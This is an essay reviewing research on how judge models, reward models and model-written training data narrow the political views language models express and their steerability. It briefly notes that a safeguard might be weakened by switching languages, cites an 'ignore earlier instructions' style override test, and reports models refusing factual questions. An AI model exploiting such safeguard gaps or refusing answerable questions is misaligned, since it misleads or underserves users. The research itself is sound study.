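Stereotypes can misrepresent a group as well as hide the differences within it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) reports both problems in four models, based on studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. The paper also identifies a problem with identity prompts themselves, which can imply that identity determines what a person thinks. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) includes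 a similar caution that survey data describe groups' past answers, not fixed properties of their members.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a check that could expose some of these caricatures. An instruction to answer as a member of a group should move the model's answers toward the group's real ones, but leave them alone on questions where the group barely differs from everyone else. It should also work when the user phrases it differently. If a model told to answer as a rural resident changes its answers both on immigration and on a question where rural and urban people agree, it is probably producing a caricature.

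A user can avoid part of the problem by naming the position instead of the people. The prompt "Make the case for lower immigration on grounds of housing" doesn't require the model to predict what a conservative or a Texan thinks. This won't help researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents, because they need the model to represent a group and the disagreements within it.

### Which views may a developer refuse to voice?

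Steerable pluralism applies only to a permitted set of perspectives, so a refusal is not always a failure. OpenAI's Model Spec sets this boundary broadly. Among its rules, thezvi lists one about presenting the whole opinion spectrum and others against promoting violent extremism, producing hateful content about protected groups and helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI says one section of the document is meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. If the models follow it, users can look up which views are off limits, and critics can dispute particular rules.

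Anthropic's constitution for Claude exempts "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or a character, from its honesty rules, as thezvi explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Some people may still feel that a model is being dishonest when it argues for a position it doesn't otherwise take, but the exemption seems right, since a user who requests a speech for one side knows that it is not the model's own assessment.

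The harder cases involve views that most people find repugnant. A novelist may need a convincing fanatic, a teacher may want students to analyze a propagandist's reasoning, and a moderator may need examples of extremist language. But someone could use the same text to recruit people to a violent movement. Liu and colleagues warn that work on steerability could help people generate misinformation or targeted persuasion at scale.

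That danger depends more on how people use the text than on the position it defends. A thousand messages in favor of a carbon tax, each written to exploit its recipient's fears, could do more damage than one historically accurate speech by a fascist character in a play. This is a reason to limit incitement and targeted manipulation rather than forbid a long list of opinions. Such a list would also give a few companies considerable power over which positions people can get help expressing. But a model usually sees only the request, not what happens to the text afterward, so any rule based on use will sometimes be wrong.

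A developer's limits on steering should at least apply consistently across languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models toward government power or individual rights. Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in English, but its answers varied much more with the prompt in the other two languages. If the resistance in English was a deliberate safeguard, users could weaken it by switching languages. Otherwise, English speakers were losing access to arguments that others could get.

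A model can also refuse to voice a view without losing its understanding of it. A model that won't write recruitment material for an extremist group still has to recognize such material to help a moderator remove it, or to explain to a worried parent what their child has been reading. Developers who exclude a view therefore have good reason to test separately whether the model can still recognize it, describe it accurately and answer its arguments.

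## Why might feedback from a model narrow opinion more than feedback from people?

Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models on one side of a question, but model-written feedback could have a similar effect by accident. A single judge model may favor one view more consistently than a crowd of human raters would, which widens the reward gap. And when models write the answers that raters compare, some views may never appear, so raters can't choose them.

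### From a reward gap to a default

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the answer's score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π₀. The number β is the strength of optimization that Dierking and colleagues varied in their experiments. They give the best possible model under this objective as

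π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z(x) and leaves the odds:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp(βΔ)

Δ is the reward gap, r(A) − r(B).

Suppose raters choose A over B a fraction p of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that implies a reward gap equal to the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The table starts from a model that gives A and B equally often.

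| Raters | Reward gap | A after training, β = 1 | A after training, β = 2 | A after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A 60% of the time | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| A judge that chooses A 95% of the time | log 19 ≈ 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the trained model reproduces its raters' split. As β rises above 1, the model exaggerates the split, and with the more uniform judge, view B soon nearly disappears. The same happens with people who disagree more, but at a higher β. Raters who split 60-40 also produce a model that answers A 95% of the time when β is about 7.3.

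The effect also depends on how often the model initially gave A. If it did so only 20% of the time, then at β = 1 feedback from the human raters would raise that to 27%, while feedback from the judge would raise it to 83%, reversing the model's default.

This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' exact split, which it can't do if developers keep only the majority's choice. It also assumes that every answer expressing a given view gets the same score, but real scores also depend on length, tone and accuracy. Finally, it assumes that training reaches the optimum, though training usually stops earlier. When developers drop the penalty, as in the final stage of Olmo 3, the optimum contains only the highest-scoring answers, and any mixture remains only because training ended before reaching it. The example also allows only two answers, so it leaves out the possibility that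 raters prefer a balanced answer to both.

The 60% and 95% are invented. Whether judge models are in fact more uniform than human raters is an empirical question.

### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

Many assistants decline to take sides on contested questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models are equally even-handed when they act as judges. The test used about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, from ten datasets. Topics include moral dilemmas, social norms, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions and public debates from the ProCon website. For most of the datasets that recorded people's answers, the researchers kept only questions where no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

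The researchers tested each model in several modes. When answering, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a pairwise judge, it read one answer for each side and picked the better one or declared a tie. As a pointwise judge, it scored each answer separately out of ten, and the researchers counted equal scores as neutral. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, then a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. Copies of the same model wrote the answers for judging, at up to 100 words each, and another copy critiqued them to stop either answer from conceding to the other side.

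The table shows how often each model was neutral, averaged over the ten datasets with equal weight.

| Model | Answering | Pointwise judging | Pairwise judging | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |

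On the ProCon debates, which come closest to political opinion, the models were neutral in 90% to 99% of their answers but declared ties in at most 18% of pairwise judgments. When asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o listed arguments on both sides and called it a personal decision. When acting as judges, models favored vegetarianism, citing health and the environment.

The neutrality in the first column is partly due to the prompt, which offered a neutral option. Without that option, GPT-4o's neutrality fell from 94% to 78% on the ProCon debates, and from 85% to 31% on questions where web sources conflict. But the pairwise judges also had a neutral option and rarely chose it.

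Judging was less decisive when models scored each answer separately (pointwise), and Claude was about as neutral in that mode as when answering. Averaged across most models and tasks, the two sides' scores differed by only about 1.1 points out of ten, a mild preference similar to giving one answer an 8 and the other a 9. If the developer asks only which answer is better, the label records which one won but not by how much. When the same side repeatedly wins by a little, the reward model is trained as if the preference were strong and learns a large gap between the two sides.

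Very short answers had the opposite effect. When GPT-4o judged bare replies such as "yes" and "no", it declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon pairs, compared with 18% when the answers contained arguments. Its explanations described both replies as too brief to be helpful, and in pointwise judging it gave nearly all of them the lowest score. The ties are therefore poor evidence that the judge had no preference between the positions, but they do suggest that it was mostly grading how well each answer made its case. If so, a view could lose because the model that wrote the answers argues for it less well, and the effect on training would be the same as if the judge were biased against the view.

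A low rate of ties also doesn't establish a reward gap, because a judge that never declares a tie but picks each side half the time would produce a gap of zero. On the moral, causal and linguistic questions, Radharapu and colleagues could compare how consistently judges took one side with how people had answered. Pairwise judges were generally more consistent than pointwise ones, and the more consistent a judge was, the further it was from the human split. This is the pattern assumed in the invented example. But the people in those datasets had answered the questions themselves, while the judges compared two written arguments, so this is not a comparison of human and model raters doing the same job.

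### Do judges agree more than people do?

In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judge models compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets covering chat, summaries and instruction-following. On average, two judges picked the same answer 74.0% of the time. Seven human raters agreed with one another 62.1% of the time, but they rated only 23 pairs, and the researchers had chosen 21 of those because judge models disagreed about them. The difference therefore doesn't prove that judge models agree with one another more than people do.

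The judges also disagreed with one another. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that picked a winner chose the minority answer. A developer who pooled votes from many different judges would therefore get smaller reward gaps on these pairs than one who relied on a single judge.

Cao and colleagues also looked into why judges disagree, and found that they mostly saw the same qualities in the answers but ranked their importance differently. They asked each judge to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness, and then estimated how much weight each attribute carried in the judge's overall choices. Excluding two judges whose answers depended heavily on which response came first, judges who picked different winners still agreed with each other on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout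 plans was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

Each judge's weights were very stable. When the researchers estimated them separately from two halves of the data, the results matched with a reliability of at least 0.91, while the average correlation between different judges' weights was about 0.6. This stability matters more for training than agreement between judges does, because a company that uses one judge model instead of hundreds of annotators with different priorities applies a single set of priorities to every label.

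### Which values do judges favor?

A consistent judge narrows opinion only if it consistently prefers the same views. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested this with four prompted language models and two trained reward models. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and quality of life. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 prompts, with the two answers in each pair reflecting opposite sides of a survey item, and then rewrote them in different styles.

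Given no information about the user, all six judges leaned secular and moderately towards self-expression. They tended to choose answers in which God was unimportant, national pride was low and authority deserved less respect. They disagreed on abortion, homosexuality and whether people can generally be trusted. Of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents that the researchers classified, 29% were secular and oriented towards self-expression, while the largest group, 41%, was traditional and oriented towards survival. A model trained on these judges' choices would probably drift away from the views of the largest group.

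Some of this lean may come from the language models on which developers build reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

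Across the ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, or "agency", higher than those built on Gemma, which favored words about relationships, or "communion". On average, the ten top-scoring answers for the Gemma group included five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama group included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the underlying Gemma and Llama models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

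They then trained their own reward models from both bases on the same data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after that much training. The experiments compared one-word answers, such as "Freedom" and "Love", which are very different from political arguments. But they show that the preference data doesn't fully determine what a reward model rewards.

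This complicates the contrast between feedback from people and feedback from models, because training on human labels usually involves a reward model too. A language model's leanings can also enter the formula twice, once through the starting probabilities π₀ and again through the scores. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model's score for each answer were the logarithm of the starting model's probability for it. Training would then raise the starting odds to the power 1 + β. With β = 1, a model that initially favored one of two answers 60-40 would end up favoring it 69-31, even though no rater had expressed a preference between them.

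Not every study finds a secular or liberal lean. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven older open reward models on American survey questions by converting their scores for the possible answers into probabilities. The models differed in how closely they matched public opinion overall but ranked demographic groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The groups they matched best included people from the American South and people with less formal education. One possible reason, which Elle did not test, is that a reward model that scores every option similarly will resemble a group whose members are evenly divided. It would be risky to assume that all judges lean the same way politically, but the shared rankings are still a concern because switching from one judge to another may leave the same groups poorly represented.

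Judge models can also misplace the political center. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three of them score control answers on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges agreed closely, and their average score for an answer written to be balanced was 15.5. The test measured how the judges label politics, not which answers they prefer, and the control answer may have leaned slightly left. But a developer who used such judges to filter for neutrality would select answers somewhat to the right of it.

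### Can developers steer a judge?

A judge's default leanings would matter less if developers could tell it whose values to apply. Ghate and colleagues gave each judge a profile of an imaginary user, with about 200 statements of the user's values and four about preferred style, and asked which of two answers that user would prefer. No judge chose correctly more than about 75% of the time. When given only the statements relevant to the question, the best judges were right more than 99% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the researchers kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose correctly with the relevant statements alone. Still, the judges could apply a value when it was pointed out to them, but often failed to find it in a long profile.

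The judges also favored style over values, by an average of 33 percentage points, when one answer matched the user's preferred style, the other matched the user's values, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more. By default, most of them preferred long, formal answers. If the models that write the candidate answers tend to argue for one view at length and for another briefly, a judge that prefers long answers could reward the first view more, even if it isn't sensitive to the views themselves.

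Naming a demographic group worked much less well. Elle told the older reward models in three different ways to answer as a member of a group, with very small effects. Most of the models matched the group better without the instruction. The two sets of tests differ in too many ways to say why naming a group worked less well. Ghate and colleagues used newer judges and spelled out the values, whereas Elle's prompts gave only an attribute such as age or sex, from which the reward model had to infer the values. Language models have similar trouble when they write on behalf of a group rather than from a stated position.

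Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from reference labels. Average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for each of the four judges they compared. A company could use a few hundred human labels to bring a cheap judge closer to human priorities. The attributes were mostly qualities such as clarity and detail, so the method has not yet been shown to correct a political lean. Researchers could test this by adding attributes for the views themselves, such as whether an answer argues for less immigration, and setting their weights to zero.

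### What a reward gap does to coverage and steerability

The formula directly predicts a narrower default. If a judge consistently prefers answers that favor less immigration, the model will give them more often when the prompt names no perspective. The prediction for distributional pluralism depends on where the model started, because the same shift can bring a lopsided model's answers closer to a population's opinions before it overshoots them.

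Perspective coverage across many answers falls as the less favored views become rare, but coverage within a single answer could rise or fall. In most of the studies above, judges had to choose between one-sided answers. If a balanced answer is also available and the judge scores it highest, training will make balanced answers the default, and each reader will see more views than before. A preference for long answers might also favor balanced ones, since presenting several views usually takes more space than arguing for one.

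The formula by itself predicts no loss of steerability, because it applies to each prompt separately. A judge could favor restriction when the prompt is "Should immigration be reduced?" and still give the highest score to the answer that follows the instruction when the prompt is "Write a speech in favor of more immigration." Training with such a judge might even improve steerability. This prediction could fail for two reasons. First, the judge's own leanings may affect its scores even when the user has asked for something else, and the errors in the user-profile tests suggest that judges do sometimes reward the wrong answer. Second, a real model doesn't learn each prompt separately. Dierking and colleagues found that training on ordinary questions changed how models responded to explicit instructions, an effect that the formula leaves out.

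### Views that never reach the rater

In the formula, training multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, no matter how highly people would have rated it. A rare view may also go unrated, because raters usually see only a few answers to each prompt.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday chatbot requests such as travel advice and help with writing. For each request, participants chose among four answers: Llama's default, two hand-picked answers that reflected opposite values, and a hand-picked balanced one. For most requests, the values came from the same two scales that Ghate and colleagues used. Within every country, people's choices varied widely along both scales.

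In English, answers from 21 leading models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, a region that contained only 41% of the human preferences. Annotators usually see at most four answers at once. According to the paper's text, 60% to 80% of sets of four contained no traditional or survival-oriented answer, but its averages across models show 85% of sets without a traditional answer and 70% without a survival-oriented one. If the four answers were independent and all requests alike, the 85% figure would mean that any single answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional.

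The paper gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious annotator will pick the best secular reply, and that choice will be recorded as a preference for it. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because the replies often expressed the same values in different words.

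To test whether this affects training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o as a judge, told to pick the answer closer to a target value, such as tradition. They then tried to teach that value to two Llama models with four methods: examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the candidates were ordinary samples from Llama, or PRISM's original answers from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value hardly more than they had before fine-tuning. Because the judge was instructed to favor that value throughout, this result points to the candidates as the problem. The same model served as judge in training and in the final evaluation, and it was right on only about 78% to 86% of hand-labeled pairs, but both limitations applied equally to every set of candidates.

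Replacing human-written answers with model-written ones can remove views from the candidates, and a human rater would then face the same shortage as a model. The effect is more direct when a student model learns from a teacher model's demonstrations. If the teacher argues for a view in 4% of its answers, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same, and a filter that removes unusual answers may reduce the share further. Experiments that train on model-written data can test how large these effects are in practice.

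When candidate answers leave out a view, the default stance and coverage across answers are therefore at risk first. A student loses the view only if its starting model expressed it more often than the candidates do. If the view was already rare, training just fails to restore it. Coverage within one answer narrows when every candidate surveys the arguments but omits the same position, such as reducing immigration only until there is more housing. The effect on steerability is less certain. Leaving a view out of answers to neutral questions doesn't penalize the model for expressing it on request, but a model that never practices doing so may get worse at it or fail to improve.

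The paper's remedy relies on the difference between what a model says by default and what it can say. The researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing each answer independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The prompt did not name any values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. With this method, the fine-tuned models in the training experiment beat the originals on the target value in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. One model prompted this way was a better source of candidates than 21 models sampled as usual.

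Community Alignment, a public dataset built with the method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can train on the split of opinion instead of one person's choice. This helps with both the reward gap and missing views.

Even so, 40% of the new sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival-oriented one, even though these are broad values that many people hold. A narrower position, like that of the housing group, could easily be missing more often unless the prompt asks for it. People who hold a view also might not accept the version a model writes to fill a quota of diverse values. The method works only while the model writing the candidates can still express views it doesn't give by default. If earlier training has damaged its steerability, asking for four different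 answers may produce four versions of the same one.

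## Which kinds of loss has training on model-written data been shown to cause?

To show that model-written data causes a particular loss, an experiment must compare that data with an alternative and measure that loss. Few experiments do both. The best evidence is about how model-written demonstrations affect default stances. Hardly any studies have measured the effect of model-written data on perspective coverage or steerability.

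### Demonstrations from a few teachers

Karouzos and colleagues followed three lineages of Olmo 3 models, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think lineage learned from demonstrations by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct lineage started from the Think model after this stage and trained on about 2.2 million further examples from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or preference pairs, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

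The researchers' main score is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's score each lineage kept, averaged over 15 tasks and on prompts from PRISM, many of which are about values.

| Lineage | 15 tasks, after demonstrations | 15 tasks, finished model | PRISM, after demonstrations | PRISM, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
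| Think (two teachers) | 38% | 38% | 25% | 22% |
| Instruct (broader data) | 62% | 34% | 35% | 22% |
| RL-Zero (no demonstrations) | – | 93% | – | 90–98% |

Training on demonstrations from two teachers left the Think model with 62% less variety in meaning than the base model. The Instruct lineage started from the Think model and was 38% below the base model after the same stage, so its broader data had restored some variety. For a typical task, it regained about 40% of what the Think model had lost. Preference training then removed another 23 percentage points.

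On PRISM, the Think lineage lost 78%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives that such prompts call for. That may explain part of the early loss, but the lineage with broader data ended at the same level, so more teachers seem to have delayed the loss on these prompts without preventing it.

The RL-Zero results suggest that reinforcement learning need not reduce variety much on its own. But these models were also much weaker assistants, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think model. A judge model chose the finished Think and Instruct models' PRISM answers over the base model's more than 80% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably poor answers.

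Both the Think and Instruct lineages learned largely from other models' answers, and the study had no lineage trained on human-written demonstrations for comparison. Training on millions of polished, helpful answers written by people in a consistent style might also have made the model's answers more alike. The study links the loss to demonstrations, and its early timing to how narrow their sources were, but it therefore doesn't show how much of the loss occurred because models wrote the demonstrations.

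### What a similarity score leaves out

A model's answers can become more alike in meaning without any of the three losses. A speech for lower immigration and a speech against it may share most of their vocabulary and be measured as similar, while two speeches for lower immigration, one about wages and one about national culture, may be measured as less similar. A lower semantic diversity score could therefore mean that the model has stopped taking one side, or only that it now makes fewer arguments for each side.

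The score also doesn't measure how many views a single answer contains, and none of the prompts in the experiment tested whether the model could argue for a view on request. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect a narrower range of outputs but can't determine which perspectives have disappeared.

On PRISM, the finished Think and Instruct models have almost the same similarity-based score, 0.091 and 0.090. But on the logical-conflict classifier, where scores above 1 mean net contradiction, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. If the classifier is right, Instruct, the lineage with broader data, ended up with less disagreement among its answers than Think, a difference that does not show up in the main similarity-based score.

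The narrowing is a result of training, not of the Think models writing out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the PRISM score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, so a user can't undo the narrowing by asking for a direct answer.

### Stances that come with the demonstrations

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured stances directly and repeatedly during training. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates for each topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

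They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. In WildChat, people wrote the prompts and a chatbot, which the paper identifies as GPT-3.5, wrote the answers. In Alpaca, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote both the instructions and the answers, starting from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach political views.

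Both datasets changed the models' stances anyway, usually early in training. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, and the model was close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca left the same model's neutral share almost unchanged but raised its share of pro-immigration answers by 15 points. These shifts resemble the stances in the training data. The researchers classified examples on the same topics and found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

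This is direct evidence that model-written demonstrations can set a default stance. Two model-written datasets moved the same base model in different directions, so the default depends on which model wrote the demonstrations and which prompts it was answering. No model learned from human-written demonstrations, so the size of the effect relative to human writing is unknown.

In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Both count as the same default stance by this measure, but they differ greatly in perspective coverage, which Bhatia and colleagues did not measure.

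Another limitation is that each topic's stance is an average over 50 questions. A model that always supported one immigration policy and always opposed another would appear to have mixed stances, even though it never varied its answer to either question. The averages are therefore better evidence that a default stance moved than of how narrow it became.

Some of a model's default stance may also predate its training on demonstrations. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three families of models with separate training data and found that the political skew of the data correlated strongly with the stances of most base models and of post-trained ones. The correlation doesn't establish cause, but it is a reason to measure the base model's stances before attributing a student model's stances to its teacher.

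### When the demonstrations contain no opinions

An October 2026 experiment suggests that removing every political example from a teacher model's answers may not be enough to stop it from passing on its politics. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama models to favor one of two groups on survey questions where the groups' most common answers differ. The pairs included Democrats and Republicans, as well as groups that differed in education or religion.

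They then used these models as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 ordinary questions from one of three sources: a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, or a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers trained small student models on these answers alone, then asked the students the original survey questions.

In every setting, the student of a teacher that favored one group agreed with that group more than the opposing teacher's student did. The settings covered three student models, two of them from different families than the teachers. The difference also appeared on survey questions that the teachers had not seen in training. The teachers had learned their opinions from numbered options, but the effect also appeared with lettered options and with written solutions to mathematics problems, which suggests that the students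 had not just picked up a habit of choosing certain option numbers.

Because the experiment compared opposing teachers, it is good evidence that the teachers' leanings caused the difference. However, the researchers chose teachers with clear leanings, and a commercial teacher with weaker ones might pass on much less. The experiment also shows that the students' defaults moved apart, but not that any student gave a narrower range of answers.

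Liu and colleagues also tested demonstrations that mixed opinions. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered by the training data, the models exaggerated the imbalance. For instance, if 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, more than 70% of the model's partisan answers would be Democratic.

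The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of scoring only the most likely answer. The latter could cause part of such an effect, because it makes a model that gives one option a probability of 70% appear to choose it every time. The exaggeration also remained when the researchers diluted the opinions with general task data, though it was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

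The opinions in these training sets came from human survey respondents, so human-written data can cause the same exaggeration. Model-written data carries a greater risk only if its answers are more lopsided to begin with. The earlier finding that 21 leading models rarely give traditional or survival-oriented answers suggests that, on some values, they are.

The researchers also told the trained models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the opposing group's answer. Among Llama models that favored Democrats after two stages of training, 39% of the relevant answers switched if the first stage had been balanced, and 14% if it had already favored Democrats. For models that ended up favoring Republicans, the figures were 10% and 2%. One-sided demonstrations early in training seem to make a default harder to override, which fits the sharp loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues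 produced with one-sided training. But this instruction resembles an attempt to hijack the model more than an ordinary request for another view, and no model wrote the opinions used in training.

### Preference pairs that agree with each other

After the demonstrations, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on preference pairs from one of two datasets, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Models wrote the answers in both, but GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, which came from several models, while people chose between those in HH-RLHF. The researchers used 60,908 pairs from each dataset and three training methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the starting model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred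 answer leads by a set margin.

Neither dataset changed the models' stances much. For UltraFeedback, the paper gives figures on three topics. The neutral share of answers fell by 5 to 13 points on abortion, depending on the method, and by 10 to 17 points on immigration. On climate action, SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which seems to understate the largest of them.

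Stances moved away from neutrality in all nine of these comparisons. Such a change makes stances more varied in a model that training on WildChat has made mostly neutral. One possible reason for the change, which the researchers did not test, is that GPT-4 scored refusals as unhelpful, so training on its scores undid some of the refusing the model had learned from WildChat.

The changes were small mainly because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed more in length, tone and style. If both answers to a question about immigration are balanced surveys, marking the clearer one as preferred doesn't teach the model which side to take. The judge's political leanings then have little direct effect, because it isn't choosing between two positions.

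### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

To test whether preference training could change stances at all, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of paired answers that always disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, all on the 11 topics. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer that supported a position, such as favoring immigration, and one that opposed it. The researchers read 100 pairs and confirmed that the answers took their assigned sides.

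The researchers set the labels by rule, without a person or judge model choosing between the answers. They marked the supportive answer as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as better in the other. The table shows how many percentage points the stance marked as better gained in a small Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
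|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Death penalty, support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

Training with DPO replaced one narrow default with another. On abortion, rewarding supportive answers lowered the share of neutral answers by 86 percentage points, so at least 86% of the model's answers must have been neutral before training. Afterwards, at least 84% were supportive. When the researchers reversed the labels, the same model became just as one-sided in the other direction.

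The researchers conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favors and moves the model only partway toward a stance it doesn't favor. The immigration results loosely fit this pattern, but on abortion the opposing stance gained slightly more than the supportive one. How far a default stance moves evidently depends on the topic as well as on its starting point.

PPO barely changed this model, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the stances moved further, as expected from the formula for the reward gap. PPO had a larger effect in the results for models that had first learned from Alpaca, where rewarding opposition to immigration raised the share of that stance by 37 points. The paper prints identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models in that condition, probably by mistake, so it is unclear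 which model they describe.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was also 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two methods. Some of DPO's greater effect may come from that setting, so a developer shouldn't assume that switching to SimPO would protect a model's stances.

The experiment shows what model-written feedback would do if the candidate answers disagreed and the judge consistently preferred the same side. Judge models often do prefer one side consistently, but the candidate answers in UltraFeedback mostly don't disagree. A developer who makes candidate answers more diverse to stop views from going missing could therefore give a biased judge more influence over the model's stances.

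### Changing the written principles

In Constitutional AI, a model's judgments also depend on principles that people write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, tested what happens when the public supplies them. About 1,100 Americans proposed and voted on statements about how an AI system should behave. The researchers kept the statements with the most agreement across groups of participants and turned them into instructions for comparing answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

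They trained one model on this public constitution and another on the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. The experiment was better controlled than most experiments on training data because everything else was the same, including the original training data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and presenting all sides. On OpinionQA, the survey benchmark from Santurkar and colleagues, using different principles did not measurably change which political groups the model represented best. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which survey respondents rarely do.

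Choosing statements by consensus may have left few that could favor one political group over another. Principles that liberals and conservatives both support are unlikely to lead a judge to prefer more immigration or less. They can still lead the judge to prefer neutrality, and that seems to have been their main effect on political questions.

The same principles made the model less likely to state opinions but, in the researchers' examples, more likely to explain the evidence on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model also scored lower for social bias in all nine categories of a separate test.

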